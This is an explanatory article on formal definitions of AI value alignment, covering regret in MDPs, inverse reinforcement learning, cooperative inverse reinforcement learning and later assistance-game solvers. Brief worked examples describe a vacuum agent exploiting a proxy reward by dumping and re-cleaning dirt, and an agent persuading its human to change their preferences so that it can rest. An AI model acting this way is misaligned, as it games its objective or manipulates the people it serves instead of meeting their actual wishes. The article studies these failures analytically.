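# Value alignment defined as acting optimally under a human's reward function

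## Rewards, policies and what "aligned" means in this theory

Value alignment is the problem of making an artificial agent act in accordance with human values. Most statements of the problem are informal, but reward learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, defines alignment mathematically. The human has a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an agent is aligned with that human when its behaviour is optimal or close to optimal under that function.

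*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who build a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. The paper proposes a game in which a human and an agent share one reward function that only the human knows. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), which is about testing agents rather than training them, states the shared idea most directly. It defines an agent as exactly value aligned with a human if the agent's policy is optimal under the human's reward function. Like many of these papers, it uses the word "robot" for the agent.

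### A worked example: the room and the vacuum cleaner

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a sequence of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

As an example, an agent looks after a room that can be dirty, in the middle of vacuuming, or clean. The agent can work or rest. Work takes the room from dirty to vacuuming and from vacuuming to clean. Rest leaves a dirty room dirty and returns a half-vacuumed room to dirty. A clean room stays clean either way. The true reward is that of the human who lives there, who gets 0 for each step in which the room is dirty, −2 for each step of vacuuming (because it's loud), and 1 for each step in which the room is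 clean.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy from a state is the expected sum of the rewards it collects from there onwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a room that stays clean for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The policy of always working therefore has a value of −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 from the vacuuming state and 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 from the dirty one.

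An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state. Its value, V*, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which is the calculation just made with a choice of action built in:

V*(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s) + γ · (expected V* of the next state) ]

Murphy (2025) notes in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* that an MDP can have several optimal policies, all with the same value. In the room, for instance, it makes no difference what the agent does once the floor is clean.

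According to Murphy, discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and gives more weight to rewards that come soon. This weighting can change which policy is best. At a discount factor of 0.5, a clean room is worth only 2, so the vacuuming state is worth −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, and the best policy is to leave a dirty room dirty for ever. Vacuuming breaks even at a discount factor of 2/3. What counts as aligned behaviour therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the three rewards.

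Regret is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy the agent follows, both under the true reward. The table compares two flawed agents with an optimal one at γ = 0.9. The idle agent always rests. When the room is dirty, the dithering agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to start cleaning, but once it starts, it finishes.

| State | Reward per step | Optimal value | Idle agent: value | Idle agent: regret | Dithering agent: value | Dithering agent: regret |
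|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | 0 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 | 5.73 | 0.57 |
| Vacuuming | −2 | 7 | −2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Clean | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Brown and colleagues count an agent as close to optimal if its regret is at most a fixed tolerance, epsilon, in every state. The dithering agent passes with a tolerance of 0.6 and fails with 0.5. The idle agent has no regret in a clean room, but it fails on the other two states, however rarely the room gets dirty.

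Regret also captures the kind of failure Wiener had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook example of a vacuum robot whose designers reward the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. A reward that the agent optimises in place of the true one is called a proxy reward. In the room example, suppose the agent has an extra action that empties its bag onto a clean floor, and it receives a reward of 1 each time it finishes a clean. Its optimal policy is now to cycle forever through the dirty, vacuuming and clean states. Under the human's reward, that cycle is worth about −3.65 from a dirty room, a regret of about 9.95, which is worse than the result from the agent that does nothing.

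### Conduct, and only conduct

The definition takes a policy, an environment and the human's reward function, and measures alignment as a difference in expected value. An agent that has worked out the human's rewards and maximises them on purpose counts as aligned, but so does a lookup table that happens to list the right actions, because the definition doesn't consider the agent's goals.

This is partly deliberate, because an agent that adopted the human's reward function as its own would often be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person whose morning behaviour reveals a desire for coffee. The agent should learn this and get coffee for the person, not want coffee itself. They therefore define the agent's objective as reward *for the human*, whatever that turns out to be. Brown and colleagues test only whether the two parties are aligned, which doesn't require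 recovering the agent's exact reward function.

The drawback is that a verdict of "aligned" holds for only one environment at a time. Suppose the agent's reward function is 1 for a clean room and 0 for everything else, so noise doesn't affect its reward. In the three-state room, its optimal policies are exactly the human's, and it has zero regret. Suppose a broom is then added to the cupboard. Sweeping is silent but takes two steps, while vacuuming takes one. For the human, sweeping a dirty room is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 and vacuuming it is worth 6.3. For the agent, sweeping is worth 7.29 and vacuuming 8.1, so it vacuums, at a regret of 0.99. The agent was already indifferent to noise in the first room, but its behavior there could not have revealed this.

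Another limit is that the definition uses expected reward, so two policies with the same average result count as equally good, even if one is a gamble, unless the reward function penalises the bad outcomes heavily enough.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

People can't usually write down their reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer tries to recover it from their behaviour by looking for a reward that would explain what they do, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. The literature credits IRL to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then gave three algorithms. Two assume the observer knows the person's whole policy, and the third covers the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded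 behaviour.

To work backwards from behaviour to reward, the observer needs an assumption about how the one produces the other. The simplest is that the person acts optimally. Then a single lapse, one evening on the sofa in a dirty room, rules out the true reward for good. Most later work uses a more forgiving assumption, the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people take better actions more often but not always. The probability of action a in state s is

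P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β · Q(s, b)) over all actions b)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimality.

Suppose the human does the vacuuming and the agent watches. In a dirty room, working has a Q-value of 6.3 and resting has 0.9 × 6.3 = 5.67, since resting only delays the job by a step. With β = 1 the human works 65% of the time, and with β = 5 about 96%. Halfway through vacuuming, the Q-values are much further apart (7 for continuing and 3.67 for giving up), so the human continues about 97% of the time even with β = 1. Much of the model's appeal is that it predicts fewer mistakes when they would lose more reward.

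Under this model, an agent can use Bayesian inference to learn the human's reward function from observed choices, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that vacuuming costs the human 2 per step or 10. At a cost of 10 the job isn't worth doing, and a human with β = 1 would start it only 29% of the time. If the agent sees the human start once, the probability of the lower cost rises from 50% to 69%. A second sighting on another day raises it to 84%. If the agent had assumed a perfectly rational human, one sighting would have ruled out the higher cost. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to other kinds of evidence,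 including comparisons between two courses of action, physical corrections, and use of the off switch, since a person who turns the agent off has chosen not to let it continue.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula as the least committal distribution (the one of maximum entropy) for a person who on average settles for a choice within some margin of the best. That is a reason to use it when nothing else is known about the person's errors, but it is weaker as a claim about people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an equally intuitive account of noisy choice. In these models, a person maximises exactly, but over utilities that random disturbances have shifted. The paper also argues that accurate inference will need richer models of human limits. *Human irrationality* (2021) lists systematic errors: people overestimate their control over random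 events, expect good outcomes too often or too seldom, and sometimes care only about the most intense moment of an experience. A Boltzmann human makes random errors but has none of these biases. If someone consistently overestimates how unpleasant vacuuming will be, an observer using the model would therefore conclude that they really do mind it that much.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

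Even with a perfect model of the human, many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward function that gives 0 everywhere, because every policy then has a value of 0 in every state and is therefore optimal. This all-zero reward belongs to every policy's consistent reward set, the set of rewards under which that policy is optimal. An IRL algorithm that returned it would fit the human's behaviour perfectly without learning anything from it, and an agent optimising it would have no reason to prefer vacuuming to resting or dumping dirt on the carpet. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

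Scaling is a milder case. Multiplying the human's rewards by 100, to get 0, −200 and 100, multiplies every value by 100 but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A perfectly rational human would act the same way under either set of rewards. An agent that learned the wrong scale would still be aligned, because it would still choose an optimal policy. But the dithering agent's regret would rise from 0.57 to 57, so a tolerance of 0.6 has no meaning without a fixed reward scale.

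The scale of the rewards does affect a Boltzmann human's behavior. If the rewards double and β stays at 1, the human starts vacuuming 78% of the time instead of 65%. But if the rewards double and β halves, the figure is 65% again, so an observer can infer the scale from behavior only if they already know how reliable the human is.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out the extent of this ambiguity for several kinds of data. They also identify further changes to a reward that leave optimal policies unchanged, of which potential shaping is the best known. They point out that some ambiguity remains even with infinite data, but that it is harmless if every reward the learner might settle on leads to the same result in use. By that criterion, an unknown scale is harmless when the agent only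 needs an optimal policy, but the all-zero reward is not, because most of the policies that are optimal under it are bad for the human.

### What the definition takes for granted

Every calculation above depended on the three numbers given for the room. For a real person, somebody has to find the numbers, and it isn't obvious that they exist, or that a person has one true reward function at all. Murphy reports the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, and adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

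If people do have a reward function, it is unclear whether an agent can learn it. A person's behaviour is consistent with many reward functions, and any inference from behaviour to reward depends on an assumption about how the person errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their game that the human's reward parameters are static. Suppose instead that the agent can persuade the human, so that a dirty room comes to give them 1 per step, the same as a clean one. If the agent does this and then rests forever, its regret from the dirty room is 6.3 under the human's original reward and zero under their new one.

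## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: a game with one shared reward

The obvious way to build an aligned agent is to have it watch a person, infer their reward function with IRL, and act on the result. One of the two flaws Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find in this plan is that an agent watching someone who likes coffee would try to get coffee for itself. They avoid this by making the agent's objective to maximize the human's reward.

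The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as though nobody were watching, which is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is, and warns what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. Standard IRL does not model this kind of teaching, or a learner who asks what a button does or makes an undrinkable first cup under supervision.

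Even a human expert who acts flawlessly may be unable to show an IRL agent what they want. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. At one stage, the only efficient move for a human who wants shape A is to put a block at the side. A human who wants shape B could equally well put it at the side or on top. An IRL agent therefore treats a block at the side as twice as likely under A as under B. If the agent initially gave A a probability of 1/4, it raises that to 2/5 after seeing the move, but it still favours B and finishes the wrong shape. A block on top would only have strengthened its belief in B, so the human has no move that leads to A. The same happens whenever the initial probability of A is below 1/3. An agent that expected the human to be teaching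 would do better, because it would reason that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore put both parties in one game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Formally, it is a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of world states.
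- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the agent (the "robot").
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability of the next state, given the current one and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible "static reward parameters". Only the human observes the actual parameter, θ.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is a probability distribution over the first state and the reward parameter.
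- γ is the discount factor.

This is mostly an MDP with a second actor. The agent has to learn the parameter θ, which could be as simple as one number for how much the human minds the noise of a vacuum cleaner. "Static" means θ keeps the same value throughout the game, while the state s changes.

The game starts with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀, so the agent knows which rewards are possible and how likely each one is. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions. The human's policy can depend on θ and the whole history of states and actions, while the agent's can depend only on the history. The history doesn't include rewards, because the agent could use them to work out θ.

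An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the draws from P₀. The reward has no term for teaching or learning. But the human and the agent both get more reward if the agent knows what the human wants, so both have a reason to communicate whenever the gain outweighs the reward lost by doing so.

Assuming that both players know P₀ is a large assumption. One reviewer, in the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2016), found it strange that both should know the distribution of θ, and suggested reading P₀ as the agent's own prior belief. Someone still has to choose that prior, and in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, said he would fit it to data for a product with many users and make it as broad as possible for a worst-case safety analysis. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed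 out that Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the truth. Hadfield-Menell's example was Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. If Θ contains no reward function in which regret matters, the agent cannot learn one, however long it watches.

The idea of helping someone with a hidden goal is older than CIRL. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) define a hidden-goal MDP, in which a person picks a goal at the start of each episode, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The assistant sees the world and the person's actions but not the goal, and tries to maximise the person's total reward. Their model includes the person's policy as a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action in each state for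 each goal. The rule may be far from optimal, but it does not depend on the assistant's beliefs, so the person cannot decide to teach. CIRL instead solves for the human's policy along with the robot's.

Fern and colleagues also show that finding a good assistant policy is PSPACE-complete even if every action's outcome is certain, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Their proof relies on a perverse case in which the person's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it's too late to help. For problems where the person is competent and unhelpful suggestions do no harm, they show that a short-sighted assistant does almost as well as one that knows the goal. Its shortfall is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal was to begin with.

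*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) traces the wider family of assistance games to both papers. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that CIRL was meant as the simplest base case of that family, which also includes the off-switch game, where an agent decides whether to let a human switch it off.

### Replacing two players with one planner

Finding an optimal pair of policies means solving a decentralised partially observable MDP, in which the players know different things and each has to anticipate the other. Such problems are generally much harder than MDPs. They are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the players' information differs only in θ, which never changes.

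Theorem 1 of the paper uses this to turn any CIRL game into a problem with a single decision-maker. This problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP whose actor sees only part of the state, and it has |S| · |Θ| hidden states. Any pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in the POMDP that collects the same sum of rewards.

The single actor is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the agent an action. The human's right action depends on θ, so the coordinator gives the human a decision rule that lists one action for each possible θ. The human takes the action listed for the actual θ, and the coordinator uses that action to update the probabilities of the different values of θ. A hidden state is a world state together with a value of θ, so a room with three states and ten candidate values of θ has 30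 hidden states. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player had observed so far.

The actor in a POMDP can always act optimally using only a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Here the world state is visible, so only θ is uncertain, and the coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the agent's. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the agent's belief (Corollary 1 in the paper). The agent can forget what happened on a hundred mornings in the kitchen as long as it keeps the resulting distribution over θ. The human has seen the same events and knows the same prior, so the human can also calculate this belief and judge what the agent still needs to learn.

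The agent's belief about θ depends on what the human would have done if θ were different. The agent learns little from two staples on a desk unless it knows which values of θ would have led the human to make something else. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, who use the same tuple ten years later, call this dependence on the human's whole policy a distinctive feature of assistance games.

The theorem keeps the number of states small but makes the number of actions very large. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator has to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 decision rules at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the action space is much larger. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) point out that it grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters,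 and give a method that removes this exponential growth. A NIPS reviewer had called the proof in the submitted version "either wrong or not clear enough", but Malik and colleagues take the reduction as established.

### Paperclips and staples

The paper's other two theorems are about apprenticeship, a CIRL game with two phases. The human and the agent take turns acting in the learning phase, and then the agent acts alone in the deployment phase.

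Theorem 2 says that in deployment the agent should maximise reward for the mean θ under its belief. The agent will learn nothing more about θ, so all it can do is pick the plan with the highest expected reward. The expected reward of a plan is the same as its reward under the average of the possible reward functions. If the reward is linear in θ, this average is simply the reward function at the mean θ. (If it isn't linear, the agent has to average the reward functions themselves.)

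In the paper's example, a human and an agent make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The human first makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The agent then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. There is no discounting.

Suppose the human is greedy and maximises the reward from their own turn. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An agent that sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 67.5, while 50 staples and 50 paperclips are together worth 50, so the agent makes 90 staples.

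Now let θ be 0.49. The human is almost indifferent between the two products but makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. The agent then makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, which is 4.1 less than the 50 that fifty of each would have been worth. If the human had made one of each, the agent would have taken that as a sign that θ is 0.5 and made 50 of each. The human would have given up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.1 on the agent's.

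By Theorem 3, there are apprenticeship games in which, if the agent interprets the human's behavior as an expert's and responds optimally, the human's best response to that agent is to stop behaving like an expert.

How far from 0.5 should the human go on doing this? If they make two staples, the pair ends up with 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If they make one of each, the pair has 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The two are equal when

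92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these limits, the human should make one of each. The agent then has no reason to change its replies. If the human makes two staples, θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still the agent's best reply. If the human makes one of each, θ is between the two limits, with a mean of 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the two policies are an equilibrium.

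Averaged over all values of θ, a greedy human and an agent that responds optimally earn 69. With a human who teaches, they earn 69.27, and if the agent had known θ from the start, they would earn 69.28. So in this game teaching recovers nearly all the reward lost to the agent's ignorance, but that loss is small. The teaching human acts differently from the greedy one only in a middle range that covers about 11% of the possible values of θ. A single game in which expert behaviour isn't the best response is enough to prove the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show how much teaching usually helps.

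Another reviewer asked whether the result depended on the human and the agent having different abilities. In this example it does. The agent's mixed option comes with ten extra items and the human's doesn't, so the agent needs information that the human's own best action doesn't reveal. If the agent could make only the human's three combinations, two staples would be its best choice for every θ below 0.5, and it could learn everything it needed from the greedy human's action.

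### Simulated teachers on a grid

For a bigger test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a navigation task in which the two players have the same abilities. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid, starting from the middle, while the agent watches. In the second half, the agent steers the robot itself, starting from a random square. The reward of a square depends on how close it is to certain fixed points, and θ gives each point a weight from −1 to 1. The tests used either 3 or 10 of these points.

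The agent learned with maximum-entropy IRL, an algorithm that assumes a noisily rational demonstrator. It looks for a reward function under which people would, on average, pick up the same amount of each feature as the demonstrator did. The expert human simply maximised reward during the demonstration. The instructive human chose a path τ to maximise

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is how much of each feature the path picks up, and φ_θ is how much the agent would expect to see from a human with the true θ. The first term is the reward from the path itself. The second penalises paths that would mislead the agent about θ, and η sets the balance between the two. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the agent learns where the maximum is and little else, while the instructive human visits both good areas.

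The experiment gave each of 500 random values of θ to both kinds of human. It measured three quantities: the agent's regret, the difference (KL divergence) between the paths produced by the learned and true rewards, and the distance between those two sets of rewards. The averages are from Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Lower is better in every row.

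| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence between paths | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with F statistics above 962 (a value near 1 would mean no effect) and p < 0.0001. The improvement is much larger than in the office-supply game, and a difference in abilities can't explain it. A more likely reason is that the agent starts its own half of the game somewhere else on the map, where it needs to know about areas that an expert would never have visited. With 10 features, regret fell by almost three quarters although the learned rewards were hardly any closer to the true ones, so an agent can evidently get much better at acting for someone without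 a much more accurate estimate of what they want.

The experiment involved no people, and one reviewer asked for a test on real data. The simulated teacher knows exactly how the agent learns, which few real teachers do. Another reviewer wondered whether the expert did badly only because the agent saw a single demonstration, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. Over several demonstrations from different starting squares, the expert would eventually have shown the agent more of the map.

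A follow-up experiment varied how rational the agent expected the human to be, using a parameter λ that plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann model. The instructive human's regret was lowest at intermediate values. If λ is 0, the agent treats everything the human does as random noise and learns nothing. If λ is very large, the agent expects exactly optimal paths, and since many rewards have the same optimal path, the human cannot show the agent which one is right. The block-stacking human who wanted shape A had the same problem. At intermediate values, the agent allows for some mistakes, so the human can teach it more.

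Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach rather than demonstrate, a prediction about people that neither the theorem nor the simulation tests. Designers still have to choose whether the agent should expect teaching, because an agent that does will misread a person who is simply doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a common payoff, a literal agent with a human who teaches does better than an agent that expects teaching with a human who doesn't. This follows if the literal agent is the best response to a literal human and the teaching human is the best response to a literal agent. Starting from the literal pair, the payoff can only go up if the human begins to teach, and can only go down if the agent begins to read lessons into ordinary behaviour. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person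 the agent will meet therefore has some reason to assume the literal kind.

### Does the game define alignment?

In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". The solution to the problem they define is a pair of policies, one for each player. Unlike the regret test for the vacuum-cleaning agent, this definition doesn't provide a test that a particular agent could pass or fail.

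The closest thing to such a test is the concept of a best response, which Hadfield-Menell defines separately in the thesis. An agent's policy is a best response to a human's policy if no other agent policy would earn more expected reward when paired with it. One could call such an agent aligned, but only for that human policy and that prior. The judgment would also be based on the average over all the rewards the human might have had, rather than on the one the human actually has.

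An agent that is optimal on average can still do badly for the person it is helping. The agent that made 90 staples for the greedy human did the best it could with what it knew, but had a regret of 4.1 under the actual θ. Even the optimal pair leaves some regret. At θ = 0.445, 50 of each would be worth 0.05 more than 90 staples, but the human would have to give up a reward of 0.11 to tell the agent so, so the human makes two staples. The regret is much larger if θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and the agent has to act before it has seen anything. The mean of θ is then 0.5, so by Theorem 2 the agent makes 50 of each, for a reward of 50. Whichever value is true, 90 of the right product would have been worth 90, so the agent is certain to have a regret of 40 even though it followed the best policy in expectation.

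The two standards differ when the agent is still uncertain about the human's reward. The agent in this last example is badly misaligned by the regret standard, but by the standard of the game it has done nothing wrong, since no policy available to it would have done better on average. The game's standard seems fairer to the agent, though regret is closer to what the person affected would care about.

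The game also assumes part of what one might want a definition of alignment to explain, because it stipulates that the agent's payoff is the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer has to find incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. They argue that misalignment in AI arises entirely from the difference in information, because if people could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. This argument assumes that a machine will pursue whatever objective its designers give it, and the game doesn't help if that assumption is false.

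The human is also idealised, because they know θ from the start and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that how realistic this is depends on what θ represents. If θ is what a person would want overall, something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, it might well be constant, but it's doubtful that the person knows it, and its connection to their behaviour could be very complicated. If θ is how they feel from day to day, they probably know it, but it isn't constant. He also gave the example of someone from a society without tea or coffee. An agent would be wrong to treat their first choice between the two as their preference, because they have to try both before their choices show which they prefer.

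The 2016 paper emphasises the difficulty of coordination. The optimal policy pair is the best that the human and the agent can do if they agree on their policies before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that computing this pair is not the same as solving the game. They write in their conclusion that the reduction to a POMDP assumes one could program both players to follow a set policy, which is "clearly infeasible in reality", though it may help in training people to be better teachers.

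Hadfield-Menell proves in the thesis that two policies can be best responses to each other and still earn less than another pair would. In his example, a human demonstrates a task on a map where lava plays no part, and the agent later has to choose between a map with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to like lava or to dislike it just as strongly, and can choose from several equally good routes in the demonstration. If the human picks a route at random, the agent learns nothing about lava and has to guess. The human has no reason to choose more carefully if the agent ignores the choice of route. These policies are therefore best responses to each other, but the agent makes the wrong choice half the time.

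The human and the agent could do better with a code in which one route means "I like lava" and another means "I don't". But the opposite code would work just as well, and nothing in the game favours either. If the human uses one and the agent the other, the agent makes the wrong choice every time. In the office-supply game, a similar mismatch would occur if the human cared only about staples and made two, and the agent took this as code for paperclips. Together they would earn 2 instead of 92.

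Hadfield-Menell described this on the AXRP podcast as a tension between how much a person can communicate and how robust the communication is. With an arbitrary code, a person can convey any amount of detail about what they want, but a small mismatch could leave the agent minimising their reward. Imitation conveys less, but it relies only on the assumption that people roughly do what they want, and it puts some limit on how bad the result can be. In the same interview, he called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool and said that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself do much to reduce existential risk.

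Later work has studied how two players could reach a good pair of policies without agreeing on one first. A technical note, *general cooperative inverse rl convergence*, gives conditions for ending up close to an equilibrium, which it describes as "arguably very strong". Even then, the equilibrium may not be a good one, as the lava example shows. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) write that coordination is still a fundamental challenge even though the players have no conflict of interest. Their efficient learning methods, which need no prior agreement, are guaranteed to approach only about 63% of the reward of the best pair of policies.

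## Assistance games since 2016: computing and learning near-optimal help

Putting an optimal pair of policies into practice requires computing it and having the human play their half. Since 2016, researchers have made the computation much faster, modeled the human more realistically, and often settled for help that is only close to optimal. The benchmark for "optimal" is sometimes the best pair of policies and sometimes only the agent's best response to one particular human.

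### The first solvers

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced the perfectly rational human of the original game with a Boltzmann-rational one. The human's Q-values include the effect of each action on the agent's belief about θ, so the human tends to teach, and the agent interprets the human's actions as teaching. Because the Q-values and the agent's interpretation depend on each other, the solver looks for a consistent pair, working backwards from the end of the game.

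They tested this in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. With β = 5, the human and the agent cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a standard IRL agent paired with a human who ignored what the agent was learning. With β = 1, the human's actions were mostly noise, so teaching helped little. The two figures fell to 29% and 24%, close to the result of picking a recipe at random.

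Malik and colleagues removed the need for the coordinator to consider exponentially many decision rules. Their solver evaluates one complete agent plan at a time, including the agent's response to each possible human action. Given that plan and a value of θ, the human's best action is easy to calculate, because the human has nothing left to find out. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the options at each step from 81 to 3, and the solving time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory and the new one took 0.16 seconds.

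The new method also works for a human who makes mistakes, provided the agent knows how the human's choices depend on their Q-values. It works less well if the human doesn't teach. In simulations with four recipes, the human and agent succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even noisily. When the human just did the task, they succeeded about 70% of the time if the human was rational and 40% if the human was noisy. A pilot study, which Malik and colleagues call "very preliminary", found some signs that real people do teach.

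### Treating the human as part of the environment

The problem gets simpler if one optimises only the agent's policy. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit Rohin Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that, for any fixed human policy, finding the agent's best response means solving a single-agent POMDP. The human becomes part of the environment, θ is the hidden part of the state, and the human's actions are evidence about it. Fern and colleagues had built their hidden-goal model in much the same way.

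Responding optimally to the human is a weaker benchmark than finding the best pair of policies. As the lava example showed, an agent can meet it and still earn less reward than a better pair would. Someone also has to supply a model of the human for the agent to respond to, and an agent that is optimal for the model may not be optimal for the person.

### A building game with 10^400 goals

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where θ is the plan of a house and there are over 10^400 possible plans. Only the human knows the plan. Both the human and the agent can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations and place or break blocks. Each correct change to the building adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

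They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without planning ahead, but the agent ended up building almost nothing. The shared reward depends on the human's actions as well as the agent's, and even a sensible guess about the next block is often wrong, so early on the agent could learn little except that placing blocks tends to lose reward.

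AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses moves by tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The search needs to know what position follows each move and what reward it brings. An agent in an assistance game knows neither, because the next state depends on the human and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that takes the history so far and produces four outputs:

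- a probability for each action the agent could take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

In each simulated step, the search picks an agent action, favouring those with a high estimated value and those it has seldom tried. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, computes the resulting state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it uses the network's estimate for the rest of the game and updates the values of the actions that led there. After many simulations, the agent takes one of the actions the search tried most often.

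Suppose the network gives a 70% probability that an empty spot should hold stone. The expected reward for placing stone there is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the agent has reason to place it. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so it is better for the agent to leave the spot alone until the human's actions provide more evidence.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses that had not appeared in training, with a simulated human who imitated recorded players.

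| Assistant | Goal completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

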